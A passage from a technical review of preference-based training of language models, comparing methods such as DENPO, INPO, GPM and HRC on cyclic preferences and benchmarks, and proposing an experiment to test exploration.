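| Finds C and aims for the Nash policy | 44% | 23% | 33% | C, 56% |

The first learner has the right target, but it has seen only A and B, so its data contain no cycle, and A is the Condorcet winner of the two. A learner that explored would fix this by finding C.

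The second learner has found C and learned all three winning rates, but it produces C only once in 22,000 responses. The fitted rewards in such a cycle are equal, so the policy stays where it started. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of equal rewards more certain.

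## Training experiments with language models and robots

The guarantees for exploratory learners assume that each update fits the data exactly and that training can run for many rounds. Language model experiments usually stop after three rounds, each with a few hundred small adjustments to a network with billions of parameters. These experiments can still show which methods work in practice.

### XPO, INPO and DENPO on one model

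Nan and colleagues compared three methods. XPO adds optimism to a reward-based method, and INPO is designed to reach the Nash policy through self-play. DENPO, the practical version of their own ENPO algorithm, adds an explorer and a stabilizing term to INPO. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, for three rounds of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts each, and ran each setting three times.

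The table shows average win rates after the third round. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4-Turbo and corrects for length, because judges tend to favor long answers. Arena-Hard uses an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 34.8% | 36.4% |
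| XPO | 40.8% | 47.1% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step size | 45.8% | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default step size | 44.3% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| INPO, eight times the step size | 26.8% | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, eight times the step size | 47.9% | 58.3% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, INPO did slightly better than DENPO. At the largest step size, INPO fell below the starting model in every run, while DENPO got its best results. The KL weight was also four times smaller in those runs, so the step size was not the only change.

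With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the best DENPO setting beat the best INPO setting by 2.1 points, or about 2.3 standard errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the lead was 4.6 points and much clearer. XPO had only one setting, while INPO and DENPO had four each, so some of XPO's deficit may come from less tuning. The comparison also leaves out online DPO, which is essentially XPO without its bonus, so the results don't establish whether optimism helped XPO.

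DENPO takes about 16 GPU-hours per round, compared with 7 for INPO. To allow for this, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run for six rounds. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the run's best checkpoint scored 45.2%, but its score had dropped to 37.8% by the end. A DENPO run with similar computing time scored 46.5%.

All the settings were far outside the range the theory covers. At the default KL weight of 0.0025, ENPO's convergence result for known preferences holds only for step sizes η up to about 0.01, but the experiments used 133. Each round of training was too short for the networks to complete a step that large.

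DENPO also replaces the search for ENPO's explorer with a simpler problem, whose exact solution is

explorer(i) ∝ π_{t−1}(i) (π_t(i)/π_{t−1}(i))^(1/b),

where π_{t−1} and π_t are the policies before and after the latest update and b is a positive constant. With b = ½, the explorer repeats the latest change once more. It therefore explores in the direction in which the policy is already moving. In the earlier example where INPO might miss the best response for billions of comparisons, this explorer would almost never write that response either. DENPO's results are thus weak evidence for ENPO's kind of exploration, and its stabilizing term may explain much of the gain at large step sizes.

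The experiment doesn't directly test intransitive preferences, because all the training feedback came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model whose scores cannot form a cycle. INPO and DENPO therefore can't have beaten XPO by handling cycles better, and INPO's collapse at large step sizes can't be the circling that cyclic preferences cause. For XPO and INPO, the researchers also used the scores to keep only the 70% of candidate pairs with the largest reward gaps, which a judge that only picks winners could not supply.

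### Models that can represent a cycle

One way to get cycles into the feedback is to use a preference model that can represent them. The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues gives each response a vector v instead of a single score. The log-odds that response i is preferred to response j are vᵢᵀRvⱼ, where R is a fixed matrix that makes the result change sign when i and j are swapped. GPM is closely related to the bilinear model described earlier, so two numbers per response are enough to represent a simple cycle.

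Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on their four constructed sets of cyclic preferences, which had 216 to 363 examples each. GPM predicted every comparison correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got between 50% and 63% right. Their description of the reward model as behaving like a random guess understates its performance. No ranking of three responses can agree with more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so no reward model could score above 67% on complete cycles. The test reused the training examples with different pairs, so GPM's perfect score doesn't show that it would recognize cycles in new prompts.

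Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness of GPM. With two numbers per response, it in effect places the responses around a circle, and each beats those in the next half-turn. A cycle has to go all the way around, so no further response can beat all its members. Four numbers per response can solve this, but Huang and colleagues instead add an ordinary reward. In their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), the log-odds are

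r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ,

where W plays the same role as R.

One experiment tested HRC and GPM on sets of four responses in which one beats the other three, and those three form a cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the score for a model that recognizes the best response and guesses on the three pairs without it. Accuracy then climbed towards 100% in the models that learned the cycle. HRC finished the first stage sooner than GPM with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. GPM with two numbers never learned the cycle.

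But a learner looking for the Condorcet winner doesn't need to represent this cycle. The best response in these sets always beats the others, so an ordinary reward model would also rank it first. When a cycle includes the best responses, HRC's extra reward gives it no advantage over GPM.

On ordinary preference data, a richer model helps modestly. Zhang and colleagues report that, with Gemma-2B as the base model, GPM scored 82.3% on the benchmark RewardBench and a reward model scored 74.9%. When Huang and colleagues trained both kinds of model, GPM scored 81.0% and the reward model 79.8%. Most of the original gap disappeared because the reward model did better.

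### Policies trained with these models

Predicting comparisons better does not necessarily produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with feedback from either a reward model or GPM, using two self-play methods, SPPO and General Preference Optimization (GPO). SPPO raises the probability of responses that often beat the policy's other responses. GPO uses average log-odds instead of win rates, which slightly changes the target. In the earlier cycle, where A beats B 90% of the time and the other two probabilities are 60%, this change raises C's equilibrium weight from 67% to 73%.

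The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results after the third round, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each cell lists the figure for the reward model first and GPM second.

| Size of feedback model, training method | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1%, 45.6% | 40.0%, 36.1% | 2,136, 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2%, 48.3% | 42.2%, 37.7% | 2,151, 2,582 |
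| 8B, SPPO | 40.9%, 41.6% | 42.6%, 39.5% | 1,948, 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6%, 41.5% | 40.4%, 39.0% | 1,969, 3,249 |

GPM produced higher plain win rates in all four cases, but lower ones after the correction for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may give higher scores to answers that address several aspects of a prompt. That is possible, but the judge's bias toward long answers is a simpler explanation.

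Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their feedback models had learned from a general collection of about 80,000 comparisons, not from the constructed cycles. The length-controlled win rates after three rounds, up from 33.1% for the starting model, were:

| Feedback and training method | Feedback model built on Gemma-2B | Feedback model built on Llama-3.1-8B |
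|---|---|---|
| Reward model, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.3% | 41.1% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.0% | 40.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.8% | 41.9% |

DSPPO is a version of SPPO that changes the balance between HRC's two parts during training. In round t it multiplies the reward part by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − λ/√t. The best results came from λ = 1, which played down the cyclic part throughout training, giving it a weight of zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third.

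Tests of other λ values also make it hard to credit HRC's gains to better handling of cycles. With the larger feedback model, setting λ to −1, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, lowered the win rate to 38.7%. Setting λ to 2 reversed the cyclic part by making its weight negative, yet the win rate was 40.2%, almost the same as with equal weights (40.6%). This evidence is limited because these are single scores and a larger λ also strengthens the reward part. In one trained HRC model, the average of the vectors was well away from zero, so the "cyclic" part probably also held some ordinary ranking information.

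### Feedback with cycles built in

Swamy and colleagues built cycles into the feedback for SPO, their self-play method. They used continuous control tasks, in which a policy moves a simulated body and a judge compares whole trajectories. In the cyclic task, the judge combined several groups' preferences so that no single reward could explain the combined preferences. SPO consistently reached a von Neumann winner, while the baseline, which repeatedly fitted a reward model and trained on it, always ended with a deterministic policy.

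This is consistent with the earlier result that a reward fit gives equal scores to all members of a symmetric cycle, because a fit to limited data leaves small differences between the scores, and training with a small KL weight magnifies them.

SPO also did well on tasks without cycles. It learned from fewer samples than the baseline when a single reward explained the preferences, and it did about as well when the researchers flipped some comparisons at random. Faster learning therefore doesn't show that a method handles cycles well. The mixed policy in the cyclic task is more specific evidence of that ability.

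Pásztor and colleagues constructed preferences closer to real human judgments of text, using HelpSteer2, which has human ratings on the same five qualities as the HelpSteer data described earlier. They fitted a separate reward model to each quality and set P(i,j) to the share of the five models that scored i at least as high as j. This applies the same rule to every pair, unlike the constructions that switch criteria.

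With 20 responses per prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one cycle, but the share of triples that were cyclic was much lower. About three quarters of the prompts had at most nine cyclic triples out of 1,140. Some of these cycles probably come from errors in the reward models, three of which predicted held-out ratings with only 59% to 61% accuracy.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 1,000 steps with each of three methods. RLOO, a reward-based method, maximized the average of the five rewards. Nash-MD aimed for the Nash policy. In the third method, which was their own, a Leader writes a response and a Follower improves it. The table shows how often the row's responses beat the column's, according to the preference function used in training.

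| | Starting model | RLOO | Nash-MD | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | | | |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | | |
| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% | |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

Although most prompts had a preference cycle, the policies formed a clear ranking. RLOO had collapsed to a single reply, an apology for not discussing politics. The preference function favored short, simple answers, so the apology did well on verbosity and complexity, but it beat the starting model on helpfulness only 32% of the time.

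The collapse is a serious failure, but preference cycles may not have caused it. An average of rewards that favors brevity, combined with a KL weight of 0.001, could cause it even if preferences were transitive. The experiment also didn't test optimistic exploration.

In a larger experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with verdicts from Skywork-Critic, an AI judge that compares two responses directly. Such a judge's preferences can be cyclic even if no one designed them to be. The Leader's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.0% and the Follower's was 44.6%, up from 8.8% for the starting model. A version trained with DPO on the same prompts scored 33.4%, but the responses and feedback used to train it came from other models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

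### Benchmarks that assume a ranking

AlpacaEval tests every model against one fixed opponent, which can produce a misleading ranking when preferences are cyclic. Suppose a benchmark used response B from the five-response example as its baseline. A policy that always writes A would score 80%, an even mixture of A, B and C would score 50%, and a policy that always writes C would score 20%. A developer who trusted these scores would deploy the policy that always writes A, even though C beats A 80% of the time and no opponent beats the mixture more than half the time.

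A benchmark that compares every model with a single baseline favors the best reply to that baseline over the Nash policy. Bradley-Terry leaderboards have a related limitation, since they cannot show a preference cycle no matter how many pairs of models they compare. Arena-Hard uses the same baseline in every comparison, so a Bradley-Terry fit to its results only restates each model's win rate against that baseline on a different scale.

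Huang and colleagues checked their judge against a human, who agreed with it on 442 of 500 comparisons. Three different GPT judges also ranked their methods in the same order. These checks are useful, but they don't address the choice of opponent.

This may matter little for whole models, since GPT-4-Turbo's averaged verdicts on 20 models contained no cycle. The bigger problem is that averaging over prompts dilutes any effect of cycles that occur on individual prompts. If 2% of prompts had a cycle among their best responses, AlpacaEval would contain about 16 of them. A method that gained 10 points on those prompts would raise its overall score by 0.2 points. That is less than the standard deviation between runs of the same method in the experiments by Nan and colleagues, which was 0.5 to 2.1 points with the GPT-4-Turbo judge.

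Testing a policy against strong opponents tells us more about how close it is to equilibrium than testing it against the starting model. In the HelpSteer2 experiment, Nash-MD beat the starting model 72% of the time but lost 59.4% of the time to the Follower, which worked from its own Leader's draft. Without a KL penalty, no opponent should beat a Nash policy more than half the time. With the KL weight of 0.001, the penalty could explain the extra 9.4 points only if the Follower's KL divergence from the reference policy were at least 94 larger than the Nash policy's. Nash-MD had therefore probably not reached its target equilibrium.

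### A direct test of exploration with cyclic feedback

None of these experiments trains an exploratory method on cycles that someone has measured in a real judge. The Topological Consensus Rewards experiment described earlier did use a judge with a known cycle rate, but it removed the cycles from the feedback. A direct test could work as follows:

1. **Find the cycles.** Sample 16 responses to each of several thousand prompts, using more than one model. Have an AI judge compare all 120 pairs repeatedly in both orders, and have people check a subset. Keep the prompts on which no response beats all the others, along with an equal number that have a Condorcet winner.
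2. **Make exploration necessary.** Choose a starting model that rarely writes at least one of the best responses. Otherwise ordinary sampling will find them all, and exploration will have nothing to add.
3. **Vary the target and the exploration separately.** Train four policies with the same judge, KL weight and number of comparisons. Two would aim for a reward and two for the Nash policy, and one of each pair would explore deliberately.
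4. **Repeat the training without cycles.** Fit a reward model to the judge's verdicts and use its scores as the feedback for another four policies. If the Nash methods keep their lead here, cycles are not the reason for it.
5. **Follow the policies over time.** After each round, record how often each policy writes the members of the known cycles. This would show whether it settles, circles or collapses. At the end, train a new opponent against each policy and measure how often it wins.

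The last measurement would need about 780 independent verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting an opponent that wins 55% of the time, and about 4,900 to have the same chance of detecting one that wins 52% of the time.
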